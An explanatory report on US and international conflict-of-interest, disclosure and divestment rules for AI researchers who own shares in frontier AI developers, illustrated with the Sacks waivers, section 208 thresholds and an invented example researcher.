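# Financial disclosure and divestment rules for AI experts who own shares in AI companies

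## What do AI researchers own in AI companies, and why does it matter?

Financial disclosure and divestment rules require public officials and advisers to reveal their investments and, in some cases, to sell them. Governments apply these ethics rules to people who supervise banks, approve medicines or buy weapons. The rules matter for artificial intelligence because many of the people best able to judge an advanced AI system have worked for frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies pay their researchers partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. A researcher who leaves one of them for a government office, an expert panel or an international body may still own a large stake in a company whose products they now have to judge.

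When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, its employees held equity worth an estimated $232 billion at the offer price, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*. Few regulators have ever had to recruit from a workforce with so much equity in the firm they regulate.

### How developers pay researchers in equity

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and it gains or loses value as the company does. Young companies more often grant stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price set on the day of the grant. An employee with an option to buy a share at $3 makes $80 if it sells for $83, and nothing if the price drops below $3. Restricted stock units are promises to give an employee shares for free once certain conditions are met, usually a period of service. Private companies often add a second condition, such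 as a stock market listing.

Both kinds of award vest, meaning that the employee comes to own them in instalments, usually over about four years. Anyone who leaves early forfeits the unvested part.

How easily researchers can sell vested equity depends partly on whether the company is listed. Google DeepMind's researchers receive stock in its listed parent, Alphabet, and can sell it on most trading days. Staff of a private developer usually have to wait for a tender offer, a sale organised or approved by the company in which it or outside investors buy employees' shares at a set price. Tender offers are the main way for staff to turn equity into cash before a listing, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Some employees also arrange private sales. When the company lists, its insiders normally accept a lock-up, a period, often six months, in which they may not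 sell. Anthropic chose a staged lock-up that releases the shares in portions.

### How much they hold

The most reliable figures come from Anthropic's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, used them to count about 1.8 billion employee stock options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards. Together, these were worth close to $250 billion at the offer price of $83 per share. The totals probably include awards that have not vested, so employees would receive some of this money only if they stay.

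Fore's $232 billion, divided among about 5,300 employees, comes to roughly $44 million each, but that mean is a poor guide to what a typical employee has. Estimates from Hill.com, which CNN published and Cameron repeated, put up to 2,800 employees above $10 million and 600 early ones above $100 million. If the first figure is right, slightly more than half the staff passed $10 million, and the median holding is near that amount, less than a quarter of the mean. Hill.com modelled these holdings rather than counting them. CNBC more cautiously put at least 400 people above $100 million, and Fore used that estimate. The seven co-founders have about $20 billion each.

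The listing roughly doubled the co-founders' fortunes, by Fore's account, and employees who already held shares or old options presumably saw a similar rise. It also exposed them to daily price changes. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. They closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

| Moment | Share price | Value of 100,000 options, before tax |
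|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $8.0 million |
| Opening trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $10.9 million |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $9.4 million |
| Close, 20 November | $88.30 | $8.5 million |

Because the purchase price is so low, these options behave almost exactly like shares. Their terms give the holder very little protection, so the holder takes nearly the full gain or loss when the share price changes.

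(Press figures for the value of the company as a whole do not agree. Cameron gave $1.27 trillion at the first day's close, while Fore gave $1.5 trillion at the lower offer price. The likeliest reason is that some counts include only issued shares and others add options and similar awards.)

The best evidence for OpenAI, which is not publicly listed, comes from its tender offers. In October 2025 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors at a $500 billion valuation, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*. About 600 people took part, and some 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to a Chinese technology-news article, 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). The others sold about $8.3 million each on average. OpenAI admitted only people who had held their shares for two years, so the figures describe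 longer-serving staff. Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at an $852 billion valuation.

Tender offers show how much stock people sold, but not how much they kept. Someone who sold the $30 million maximum in 2025 may well have kept more than that. Those remaining shares have since gained value on paper, though by less than the 70% rise in OpenAI's valuation suggests, because the company also raised $122 billion from investors in the meantime.

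Even a short stay can produce a substantial holding. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, told Roytburg (2026), in *'I'm just stuck'*, that he had about $700,000 in shares. A researcher who joins a public body could therefore plausibly hold anywhere from several hundred thousand dollars to more than $100 million in shares, with the middle of that range in the millions, at least at Anthropic.

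### Leaving the company and keeping the stake

These interests usually continue after the job ends, because a person who resigns keeps whatever has vested. Former employees took part in both of the large OpenAI sales, and Anthropic's prospectus lists former employees and consultants among the people under its lock-up.

Ho said that he could not legally sell his stake until OpenAI had listed and a lock-up had expired. He apparently wants to sell at least part of it, since he thinks the leading developers are overvalued and publicly advised his former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could. People leaving Anthropic face a milder restriction. Fore reported that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. A researcher who sold everything the terms allowed and left for a public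 post in December 2026 would still hold 90% of their stock. More than half would remain locked up after the results, with further releases over the next year.

Other people keep their shares by choice. Anthropic's employee share sale earlier in 2026 was smaller than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly been willing to spend. 金融界 noted that this may have been partly because some staff expected a better price after the listing. A rule that forces such employees to sell will feel expensive to them, though it would not to Ho.

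Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over concerns about AI safety, and his announcement drew more than 115 million views. He left after four months, and Anthropic's equity starts to vest after six, so he kept none of it, according to Axios' *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Axios treated this sacrifice as adding weight to his warning because other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had done so after years of work and presumably with vested stock.

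But Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before Anthropic. His statement about Anthropic's valuation can be true while he still has a financial interest in the industry through Anthropic's closest competitor. It is hard to tell how that interest might bias him. Bad news about Anthropic alone might send customers to OpenAI and raise the value of his stake. But he warned about AI development in general, and if governments acted on that warning, they would probably lower the value of OpenAI too. On that reading, he spoke against his own financial interest. Nothing in the case suggests that money shaped what he said. The case is still a useful test for people drafting ethics rules, because a form that asked only about his most recent employer would have shown no AI equity.

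### What an international AI agency would decide

No international AI agency exists yet. Proposals for one are often modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for a roughly similar body with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Under the weaker proposals, the agency would set common safety standards and assess the evidence on risk. Under the stronger ones, it would also verify that developers and governments comply, and might license the training or release of the most capable models.

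Even the weaker version would produce findings that investors read closely. Licensing decisions are the clearest example of how the stronger powers would move share prices. A developer that has spent billions training a model earns nothing from it while a licence application is pending, and a refusal would leave the market to competitors. Approval could raise the share price as sharply as refusal could lower it, which would benefit an official who owns the stock.

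Inspections create a different problem, because an inspector who owns shares in the company could soften a report to protect their value, and could also trade on the findings before the public learned of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what a serious outside examination of a frontier developer would require: access to the inner workings of models, the training process, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The paper is about private auditors, but inspectors from an international agency would do much the same work. Much of what they would see is information that a stock trader would want about a listed company.

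Brundage and colleagues want serious incidents and new releases to trigger fresh reviews, on top of periodic ones. After an incident, the price of a developer's shares may depend on a judgment about, for example, whether the company's safeguards were inadequate or a user got round reasonable ones. A finding that the safeguards were inadequate exposes the company to lawsuits and perhaps a forced withdrawal of the product. Two honest experts can differ on such questions, so a reviewer's private interest can influence the answer unnoticed more easily than in a clear-cut case.

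Limits on training, such as a ceiling on the computing power a developer may use for one model, would affect every frontier developer at once and could help or hurt them. A ceiling hurts a company whose valuation depends on the promise of much stronger models, but it might also protect today's leader from competitors and spare it an enormous bill for new data centres. A member of the agency's staff who owns shares might not know which vote would benefit them financially. This is one reason to be wary of rules that rely on officials to judge whether a decision is to their own advantage.

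Anthropic's shares fell about 9% between the market closes on 19 and 20 November. A $10 million holding would have lost around $900,000. An adverse ruling by an agency with real powers could plausibly cause a larger loss.

### Conflicts of interest and five ways to handle them

A conflict of interest is a private interest that could sway, or reasonably seem to sway, a person's official judgment. A researcher with $10 million of Anthropic stock who reviews an Anthropic model has a conflict even if the review is fair.

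This may seem unjust to people like Coxon, who gave up a great deal of money for a principle, and holding shares clearly does not determine how a person will act. But an agency cannot observe motives, and its findings are useful only if governments and competing companies accept them. If an Anthropic shareholder signs a report that clears Anthropic, OpenAI or another country's government has an easy reason to reject it, even if the report is correct. Anthropic has applied similar reasoning to its own governance. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust of "financially disinterested trustees" with the general authority to elect a majority of the company's board.

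Shares are only one kind of private interest. Ho left OpenAI to found a company that sells training data to frontier developers, and he would still have a financial interest in keeping those customers long after selling his stock. Brundage and colleagues ask for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships in general, and for cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing. Equity is still the interest that most AI researchers have in common, and the law covering it is the most developed.

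That law and its counterparts outside government rely mainly on five tools. With disclosure, the expert reports holdings to the employer, and sometimes to the public, but keeps them. Others can then discount the expert's advice or ask for a stronger measure. Recusal means taking no part in a decision because of a conflict of interest. The expert still keeps the holdings, but the agency loses the expert's help. That is a serious loss where there are only a few frontier developers and most of the agency's work concerns them.

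Divestment is giving up the holding, usually by selling it. This removes the interest entirely, but the owner must be free to sell and able to find a buyer, and may face a large tax bill. In a blind trust, an independent trustee buys and sells on the owner's behalf without telling the owner what the trust holds. The owner still knows what went in, so the trust isn't effectively blind until the trustee has replaced the original assets. A waiver is written permission to take part in a decision despite a conflict. Agencies typically grant one when the holding is small relative to the person's wealth, or when they cannot easily find the same expertise elsewhere.

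An official might combine these tools by disclosing all financial interests, selling one holding, stepping aside from decisions about a company whose shares are still under lock-up, and obtaining a waiver for a minor interest.

### The example researcher

We can compare different sets of rules by applying them to the same invented case. The researcher in this example has left a publicly traded frontier developer and is willing to work for a government, an expert panel or an international AI agency. The researcher has the following investments.

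| Holding | Value | Restrictions on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 vested shares in the listed developer, at $100 each | $2,000,000 | Six-month lock-up |
| Shares in a second, private developer | $500,000 | Tender offers only |
| A broad index fund | $200,000 | None |

The researcher paid $100,000 for the listed shares, or $5 each, and does not yet owe tax on the $1.9 million gain. The lock-up ends on a known date, but the researcher can sell the private shares only when the company decides to hold a tender offer, and only if eligible to take part. The index fund holds shares in hundreds of companies, including some large technology firms with AI businesses.

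The researcher's $2.7 million is modest by the standards of Anthropic's staff, perhaps a fifth of the median that Hill.com's estimates suggest for the listed shares alone. It is also badly concentrated, with about 93% in two AI developers. A one-day fall like the one in Anthropic's shares on 20 November would reduce the value of the listed holding by roughly $180,000.

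## When must an official who owns AI shares step aside?

In the United States, the main rule is a criminal law, section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which forbids executive branch officials to work on government business that would affect their own finances. A researcher with $10 million of Anthropic stock can generally take a federal job and keep the stock, although some agencies ban certain holdings outright. But unless the researcher gets permission first, helping to decide something that affects Anthropic's value is a crime.

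Congress passed the law in 1962. Offenders face fines and up to a year in prison, or up to five years if they broke the law wilfully. Prosecutors rarely bring cases. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page of federal enforcement records, listed two prosecutions for the 2026 fiscal year as of August. The low count could equally reflect widespread compliance or weak enforcement.

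### What the law covers

An official breaks the law by taking part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" while knowing of a financial interest that the matter would affect directly and predictably. The Office of Government Ethics, which writes ethics rules for the executive branch, explains these phrases in *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), part of the Code of Federal Regulations.

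Personal participation means acting directly, or actively supervising a subordinate who does. Participation is substantial if the official's contribution is significant to the matter, even if someone else makes the decision. Advice, recommendations and investigation all count. For example, a technical expert who runs safety tests on a new model and reports the results to the person who signs the licence has participated personally and substantially.

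An official who must step aside from a matter may still give minor administrative help. In one of the regulation's examples, a personnel specialist owns $20,000 of stock in a company that her agency is investigating for fraud. She may still tell the investigators how many new staff they can hire. Similarly, an AI researcher who had to stay out of a model review could probably still help the testing team with routine hiring paperwork.

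The government's action must have a direct and predictable effect on the official's finances. An effect is direct if a close causal link connects the action to the value of the official's financial interest. An effect that reaches the official only through the general economy is not direct, so an official with AI shares can work on interest rates even though higher rates tend to lower technology stock prices. An effect is predictable if there is a real, rather than speculative, possibility of gain or loss. The amount does not matter at this stage.

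Whether an official must step aside depends partly on the type of financial interest. In one example from the regulation, an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency will receive a fixed pension of $500 a month from a waste company where he used to work. He may check that company's compliance with hazardous waste rules, because nothing suggests that his findings would affect its ability to pay him. Shares in the company, by contrast, would rise or fall with its fortunes. The engineer still has to consider a separate rule on impartiality, under which the test is whether a reasonable person would question his fairness. Similarly, a researcher who has left a frontier developer and sold every share still has to consider that rule.

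Section 208 also counts some other people's interests as the official's own. The list includes:

- a spouse or minor child
- a general partner in a business
- an organization that the official serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee
- anyone with whom the official is negotiating for a job or has an arrangement for one

The rules could disqualify many AI experts who own no shares themselves. An official has a financial interest in OpenAI if their spouse holds OpenAI options, or if their discussions about a job there amount to negotiation. An adult child's holdings do not count as the official's own.

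### Rules for a few developers and policy for everyone

A matter is "particular" if it focuses on the interests of specific people or companies, or of "a discrete and identifiable class" of them. A licence application from Anthropic is clearly a particular matter because it names a party, but general rules are harder to classify.

In the regulation's examples, a matter generally counts as a particular matter if it focuses on one industry or something narrower. A rule that applies only to companies with meat-packing plants qualifies, but a change to safety rules for every employer in the country is too general. A legislative proposal for broad health care reform is also too general, but putting into effect a section of it that limits drug prices is a particular matter because it focuses on pharmaceutical companies.

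On that reasoning, a rule that requires safety tests from anyone who trains a model using more than a certain amount of computing power would be a particular matter. Only a few companies train such models, far fewer than there are meat packers, and officials could probably name them all. A national strategy for AI in schools, or a requirement that all employers check their hiring software for bias, would probably not be a particular matter, even if it helped some developers sell more.

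A project can become a particular matter as it gets more specific. In another of the regulation's examples, a US ally is invaded. General discussion of how to respond is not a particular matter, but a decision to close a specific pipeline is. Similarly, a researcher with AI shares might lawfully spend months on a broad national AI strategy and then have to step aside when colleagues begin drafting the chapter on licensing frontier models, which is probably where they most need the researcher's help.

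### How small a holding is too small to matter?

The Office of Government Ethics exempts some holdings as too small or too remote to affect an official's judgment. Its *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the main limit for listed shares from $5,000 to $15,000. The Department of Commerce's *Conflicts of Interest and Disqualifications* (2019), a one-page guide for staff, uses thresholds of $15,000, $25,000 and $50,000.

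| Holding | Type of decision | Largest exempt holding |
|---|---|---|
| Listed shares in companies that are parties | Named parties, such as a licence | $15,000 in total |
| Listed shares including affected companies that are not parties | Named parties | $25,000 in total |
| Listed shares in affected companies | General rule for an industry | $25,000 per company, $50,000 in total |
| Funds concentrating on the affected industry | Either | $50,000 in total |
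| Diversified mutual funds | Either | No limit |
| Shares in a private company | Either | No exemption |

Shares owned by the official's spouse and minor children count toward the limits. The limits apply to the shares' current market value, so an official who keeps exactly $15,000 of a volatile stock could be over the limit the next morning.

The Code of Federal Regulations limits the exemptions for shares to "publicly traded" securities, which must be registered with the SEC and listed on an exchange, so none of them covers a private company. Before Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026, owning a single share could disqualify an official from a decision about the company. After the listing, an official could own up to $15,000 of the stock and still take part in such a decision. A single OpenAI share could still disqualify an official from a decision about OpenAI.

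Employee stock options may fall outside the exemption, even at a listed company. The regulation defines securities to include common stock, preferred stock, bonds and limited partnership interests, but does not mention options. An official with $10,000 of Anthropic options may therefore not be exempt, even though the amount is below the $15,000 limit.

The Office of Government Ethics generally treats a matter that affects a subsidiary as one that affects the parent, so for a former Google DeepMind researcher in government who owns Alphabet stock, a decision about DeepMind usually counts as one that affects Alphabet. A decision about one AI model may barely move the share price of a company as large as Alphabet, but section 208 has no separate exception for effects that small.

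Diversified funds get the most generous exemption. A mutual fund counts as diversified if it has no stated policy of concentrating on one industry, whatever it actually owns. An official's holding in a broad index fund is therefore exempt even if much of the fund's money is in AI companies, while a holding in a fund marketed as an AI fund is exempt only up to $50,000.

### Two decisions for the example researcher

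Suppose a US agency hires the example researcher, who owns $2 million of shares in a listed frontier developer, $500,000 in a private one and $200,000 in an index fund. The agency first asks the researcher to help decide whether the listed developer may release a new model.

The researcher has to step aside because the listed shares exceed the $15,000 limit. At the current price of $100, the 20,000 shares are worth $2 million, and the researcher could keep only 150 of them. The private shares might also disqualify the researcher on their own, even though their issuer is not applying for the licence. Refusing the licence could send customers to competitors, and with so few companies in the market, an ethics officer might well find that effect direct and predictable. The index fund is exempt.

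The second task is to write a testing rule for all frontier developers. Here the researcher could keep 250 listed shares, worth $25,000, but would have to sell the other 19,750. The researcher would also have to sell all shares in the private developer, because the rule applies to that company too and no exemption covers its shares.

The researcher cannot make either sale on the first day of work because of the lock-up and the wait for a tender offer. Until the sales are possible, the researcher can work on broad AI policy, or the agency can consider a waiver.

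### Two kinds of waiver

Any official can ask for the ordinary waiver. The official must describe the matter and fully disclose the interest to the person responsible for the appointment. Before the official starts work on the matter, that person must decide in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" that it would probably compromise the official's work.

Congress created the other waiver for special government employees who sit on federal advisory committees, such as the panels that assess new drugs. A special government employee is someone an agency appoints for no more than 130 days in a year. To grant the waiver, the appointing official certifies that the need for this person's services outweighs the potential conflict.

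The same expert can pass one test and fail the other. The example researcher has 93% of these investments in two AI developers, so it would be hard to call the interest insubstantial. An advisory committee might still be able to show that its need for the researcher outweighed the potential conflict, especially if most other qualified people owned similar shares.

Agencies must release both kinds of waiver on request, though they may withhold information that freedom of information law protects. The ethics office does not grant waivers. For White House staff, the president has delegated the decision whether to grant one to the White House Counsel.

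### The David Sacks waivers

The best-known AI case involves David Sacks, who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. He served as an unpaid special government employee and remained a partner at Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm he had co-founded.

Sacks's first waiver, dated 5 March 2025, covered cryptocurrency. It allowed him to work on "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar*. The White House evidently thought that policy for a whole industry could be a particular matter under section 208, since otherwise he would not have needed a waiver to work on it. The same may apply to AI rules, as frontier AI is a much smaller industry than digital assets.

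Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to him. The White House reasoned that his remaining private crypto investments through Craft were too small to affect his work because they made up less than 3.8% of his total investment assets. Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted this reasoning in a May 2025 letter to the ethics office (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

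The White House posted a second waiver, for AI, in June. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his stakes in foundational AI companies and large data centre operators, including xAI and Meta. The waiver used the same argument about the size of his remaining holdings. It added that many of the numerous software companies he had invested in did not yet use AI in their core business "in any material way", but acknowledged that many of them were likely to eventually.

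Officials and journalists disagree about how much he kept. The White House said that he had sold, or begun to sell, more than 99% of his holdings in companies that could pose a conflict of interest. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) counted 449 remaining stakes in companies with ties to AI. The waiver classed only 11 of these as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware, although 41 of those companies had "AI" in their names.

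Both figures could be correct. The White House counted only companies it thought might create a conflict, whereas the Times counted any company that promoted AI products or services, which by 2025 included much of the software industry. The public filings do not give the value of the stakes Sacks kept, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 449 stakes were trivial. For judging frontier developers, the sale of his holdings in xAI and Meta probably mattered more than a small stake in a chatbot start-up.

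*David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) reports two criticisms of the crypto waiver by Kathleen Clark, a professor of government ethics law at Washington University in St. Louis. She said the waiver gave percentages without dollar amounts, although 3.8% of a very rich person's assets is still a lot of money, and ignored how much the stakes might grow in value. Her second point has support in the Code of Federal Regulations, which defines a financial interest as the potential for gain or loss. Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies because a few may become worth many times the purchase price.

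Clark later called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in The Public's Radio's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*. Sacks replied on his podcast that he had given up promising investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had cost him money. He also said the ethics office had approved the waivers and found no conflicts. Warren had asked the office in May whether it supported the crypto waiver. According to that waiver, the office had been consulted, but the decision was "within the sound discretion of the agency", meaning the White House. Trump had fired the office's director a month before that waiver.

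Clark's first criticism is the stronger one for anyone designing rules for AI experts. If Sacks had $1 billion of investments, 3.8% would be $38 million. At the same percentage, the example researcher could keep only about $103,000, and so would fail a test that a billionaire passes with far more at stake. A relative test has some merit, since $38 million may well matter less to a billionaire than $500,000 does to a researcher. But the public sees the dollar amount, so a rule meant to protect confidence in an agency also needs a dollar limit.

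The "not so substantial" formula has also covered holdings that make up a large part of someone's wealth. In May 2026 an SEC personnel director used it to let an unnamed investigator keep shares in Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, according to Raw Story's *Trump official's waiver sparks SEC ethics uproar* (2026), summarising a report by the news outlet NOTUS. Craig Holman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who read the waiver, said the shares were a "significant" portion of the person's assets and wanted the agency either to make the investigator sell them or to find someone else. The waiver was one of more than 250 since Trump took office, and the only one that hid the recipient's name.

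### Who is covered?

Section 208 applies to full-time executive branch staff and to special government employees, paid or unpaid. But special government employees can keep a private job and its pay, and those on advisory committees can get the more flexible waiver. Committees may also include representatives who openly speak for a company or industry. Section 208 does not apply to these representatives because they are not government employees.

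The 130-day limit is hard to police. Any day on which the person does more than trivial government work counts towards it. The Office of Senator Warren (2025) calculated that Sacks would have reached the limit on 25 July 2025 if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. Craft said that Sacks was dividing his weeks between Washington and California to stay under it. Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that he left the post in March 2026, saying he had used up his days, and became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers.

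Universities and some non-profit groups can lend staff to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Section 208 covers these staff while they work for an agency, and their home institution's interests may count as theirs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) generally lets employees on leave from a university work on broad rules that affect their university in the same way as other universities.

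One such loan involved an indirect financial tie that the law does not cover. Benjamin Buchanan worked on AI policy in the Biden White House while Georgetown University paid his salary and the government reimbursed the university. His research centre at Georgetown received almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that some people saw this as a conflict of interest, because Buchanan helped design chip export controls that Anthropic later supported. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

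Section 208 would treat Georgetown's investments as Buchanan's own, but not those of a donor to his research centre. The article contains no evidence that he owned Anthropic shares, or that Moskovitz or the foundation influenced his advice. Addressing indirect ties of this sort would require a rule about funding, because a stricter limit on shares would not affect them.

Section 208 generally does not cover contractors, because they work for their own company. A contractor's engineer may therefore lawfully do work that would be a crime for a civil servant who owned the same stock. An agency that pays an outside firm to test AI models must put any limits on the testers' shareholdings into the contract.

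Congress also exempted its own members, federal judges, the president and the vice-president from Section 208. Raw Story reported, citing Trump's financial disclosures, that his investment accounts bought up to $1 million of Nvidia stock on 6 January 2026, a week before his administration loosened export controls so that Nvidia could sell chips to China. Section 208 could not have applied to him, whoever chose the investment. It therefore does not restrict the people with the most power over AI companies, though it would disqualify a junior analyst who owned the same shares.

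### Apparent conflicts at the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department administers US export controls on advanced chips and has a growing role in AI policy. In *Corporate Capture at Commerce*, a report for Public Citizen, Everson and Pasternak (2026) examined the financial disclosures of 112 Trump appointees at the department and identified 30 (about 27%) with what they called significant conflicts.

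The two reviewers used a script written with the AI tool Claude to download the forms from a database run by the news organization ProPublica. They then looked for the conflicts they considered most serious, and checked the officials' current jobs and past employers against LinkedIn, government websites and lobbying records. They give no fixed definition of a significant conflict in their method section. Another pair of reviewers could easily have reached a different total, and an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter ethics rules has some incentive to interpret the forms broadly.

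The count also covers more than section 208 does. Most of the published cases concern former employers and clients. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, had represented more than 50 clients as a lawyer, including Meta. Juan Caro, an official at the department's weather and ocean agency, had worked as a consultant for Scale AI, which sells data and AI services to the government. A past client is not a current financial interest, so neither man's past work would by itself require recusal under section 208. Everson and Pasternak want senior officials to sign an enforceable pledge to stay out of decisions affecting anyone they worked for in the previous two years.

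Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is a closer case. He sold his stake in the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald to trusts for his four adult children, two of whom now run the firm. According to the report, the firm holds about $1.2 billion of Nvidia stock. Section 208 would have counted the children's interests as his if they had been minors. Because they are adults, the sale put the stake outside section 208, even though it stayed in the family.

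Public Citizen's total does not measure how many Commerce officials own shares in AI companies, because Everson and Pasternak did not set out to count them. The same 112 forms would be a good place to start that count, because senior officials have to list their investments on them.

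## What has to be disclosed, and does disclosure work?

The US executive branch collects information about officials' finances on two forms designed by the Office of Government Ethics (OGE). Senior officials file a public report, Form 278e. Less senior staff and most part-time advisers file a confidential one, Form 450. An agency's ethics staff use the forms to see what an official owns, so that they can spot a conflict of interest before the official breaks section 208. Filing a form does not oblige anyone to sell shares or step aside.

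### Who files which form

The disclosure rules for executive branch officials are in *Executive Branch Financial Disclosure, Qualified Trusts, and Certificates of Divestiture* (2018), published in the eCFR, an online edition of federal regulations. Pay largely determines which form an official files. Anyone in a post above GS-15, the top grade of the general federal pay scale, files the public form, as do the president, the vice-president and most political appointees who help make policy.

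Staff at lower grades file the confidential form if they award contracts or licences, or regulate or audit outside organizations, without close supervision. One of the regulation's examples is an engineer who inspects factories and can order them to stop releasing waste. An inspector of AI developers would presumably have to file too.

Special government employees generally file the confidential form if they sit on an advisory committee or have a substantial role in making policy. Those in senior posts must switch to the public form if they work more than 60 days in a calendar year. An AI expert who advises an agency for a few days each month would therefore usually disclose nothing to the public.

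| | Public report (Form 278e) | Confidential report (Form 450) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares to report | Holdings over $1,000 | Holdings over $1,000 |
| Value | One of ten bands | Not required |
| Diversified mutual funds | Required | Not required |
| First report | Within 30 days of starting | Within 30 days, or before giving advice to a committee |
| Annual report | By 15 May | By 15 February, except for special government employees |
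| Trades over $1,000 | Within 30 days of notification, and at most 45 days after the trade | Not required |
| Public access | On written request, for six years | None without a court order, with narrow privacy-law exceptions |

(The EU form for AI experts has a higher threshold, €10,000.)

The lowest value band on the public form runs from $1,001 to $15,000. Since $15,000 is also the most an official can hold in a company's listed shares while deciding a case about it, a reader can often tell whether a holding is within that limit. The bands then widen quickly, and the top four are $1 million to $5 million, $5 million to $25 million, $25 million to $50 million, and over $50 million.

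The top band for assets that belong only to a spouse or dependent child is "over $1 million," so an official whose spouse owns $1.5 million of Anthropic stock would make the same entry as one whose spouse owns $100 million.

An ethics official at the agency normally reviews each report within 60 days. The reviewer does not have to audit it, and takes the entries at "face value" unless something is obviously missing or the reviewer knows an entry is wrong. If the report reveals a conflict, the reviewer can call for recusal, a sale, a blind trust or a waiver, usually within three months. OGE does a second review for some senior posts, including those that need Senate confirmation.

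Anyone who files a public report more than 30 days late owes $200. Someone who deliberately falsifies a report or fails to file one faces a civil penalty of up to $75,540 and possible prosecution.

### What the example researcher would report

Suppose an agency hires the example researcher for a senior post. The researcher's first public report would include these entries.

| Holding | Band on the form | Actual value |
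|---|---|---|
| Shares in the listed developer | $1,000,001 to $5,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Shares in the private developer | $250,001 to $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Broad index fund | $100,001 to $250,000 | $200,000 |

A reader would learn the names of both developers and could see that the researcher should stay out of decisions about either. The reader could also work out that AI developers make up between 83% and 98% of the listed investments. The report would also show the researcher's recent employers, because new officials must list outside positions from the previous two calendar years. Both forms cover shares in any company, so Jacob Coxon's OpenAI equity would have appeared on either one even though he had last worked for Anthropic.

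The size of the stake is much less clear, since the three holdings could be worth anything from $1.35 million to $5.75 million. The listed shares would stay in the same band at any price from just over $50 to $250, so their value could more than double without changing the entry. The entries also leave out the date the lock-up ends and the $5 purchase price, which determines the researcher's tax bill on a sale.

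A reader also could not compare the stake with the researcher's total wealth. Filers leave out some savings and any home they don't rent out, and the reports "are not net worth statements", according to the regulation. An outsider therefore could not check a waiver like the ones David Sacks received, which relied on the value of the holdings he kept as a percentage of his assets.

If the researcher sold the listed shares after the lock-up, they would have up to 45 days to report the trade. The agency would then have 30 days to release the report to anyone who asked for it. The public might learn of the sale two and a half months late, possibly after the researcher had returned to working on the developer's licence.

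On a confidential form, the researcher would list only the names of the two developers. An ethics officer would have to ask how much the shares were worth.

### Private shares, options and funds

A listed share has a market price, but for private shares officials can use a good-faith estimate, the purchase price, a recent appraisal, the latest sale, or the year-end book value, which is roughly the company's assets minus its debts. For a fast-growing AI developer, book value is usually far below what investors would pay.

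Suppose the example researcher paid $20,000 for the private shares now worth $500,000. The rules allow the researcher to report them in the $250,001 to $500,000 band, based on the latest tender offer price, or in the $15,001 to $50,000 band, based on the purchase price. A filer who uses the purchase price should add the purchase date.

Tender offer prices also go out of date. An official who valued OpenAI shares in mid-2026 at the October 2025 sale price would have understated the holding, because the shares had gained value.

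For employee stock options, OGE accepts any common pricing formula. If the value is hard to determine, the filer may instead write "value not readily ascertainable" and give the number of shares, the purchase price and the expiry date. Readers can sometimes learn more from these details than from a value band. If an official had reported 100,000 Anthropic options this way before the listing, with a purchase price of $2.91, anyone could have calculated that they were worth about $8 million at the offer price. The corresponding band is $5 million to $25 million.

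Officials must also report unvested options and stock units worth more than $1,000. An expert on leave from a developer might still have some, and would have to report the leave arrangement too.

Shares held through an investment partnership are harder to follow. Filers generally have to list each company a venture capital fund has invested in. Fund managers often also have carried interest, a right to part of the fund's profits. One of OGE's sample entries describes it as 20% of profits above a 6% return and gives no value, so a reader would not know how much the official could gain from the listed companies.

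Filers do not have to list the holdings of a widely held fund if they have no control over it and it is either open to the public or broadly diversified. A public fund that buys only AI stocks can therefore appear as a single line, although anyone can look up what it holds.

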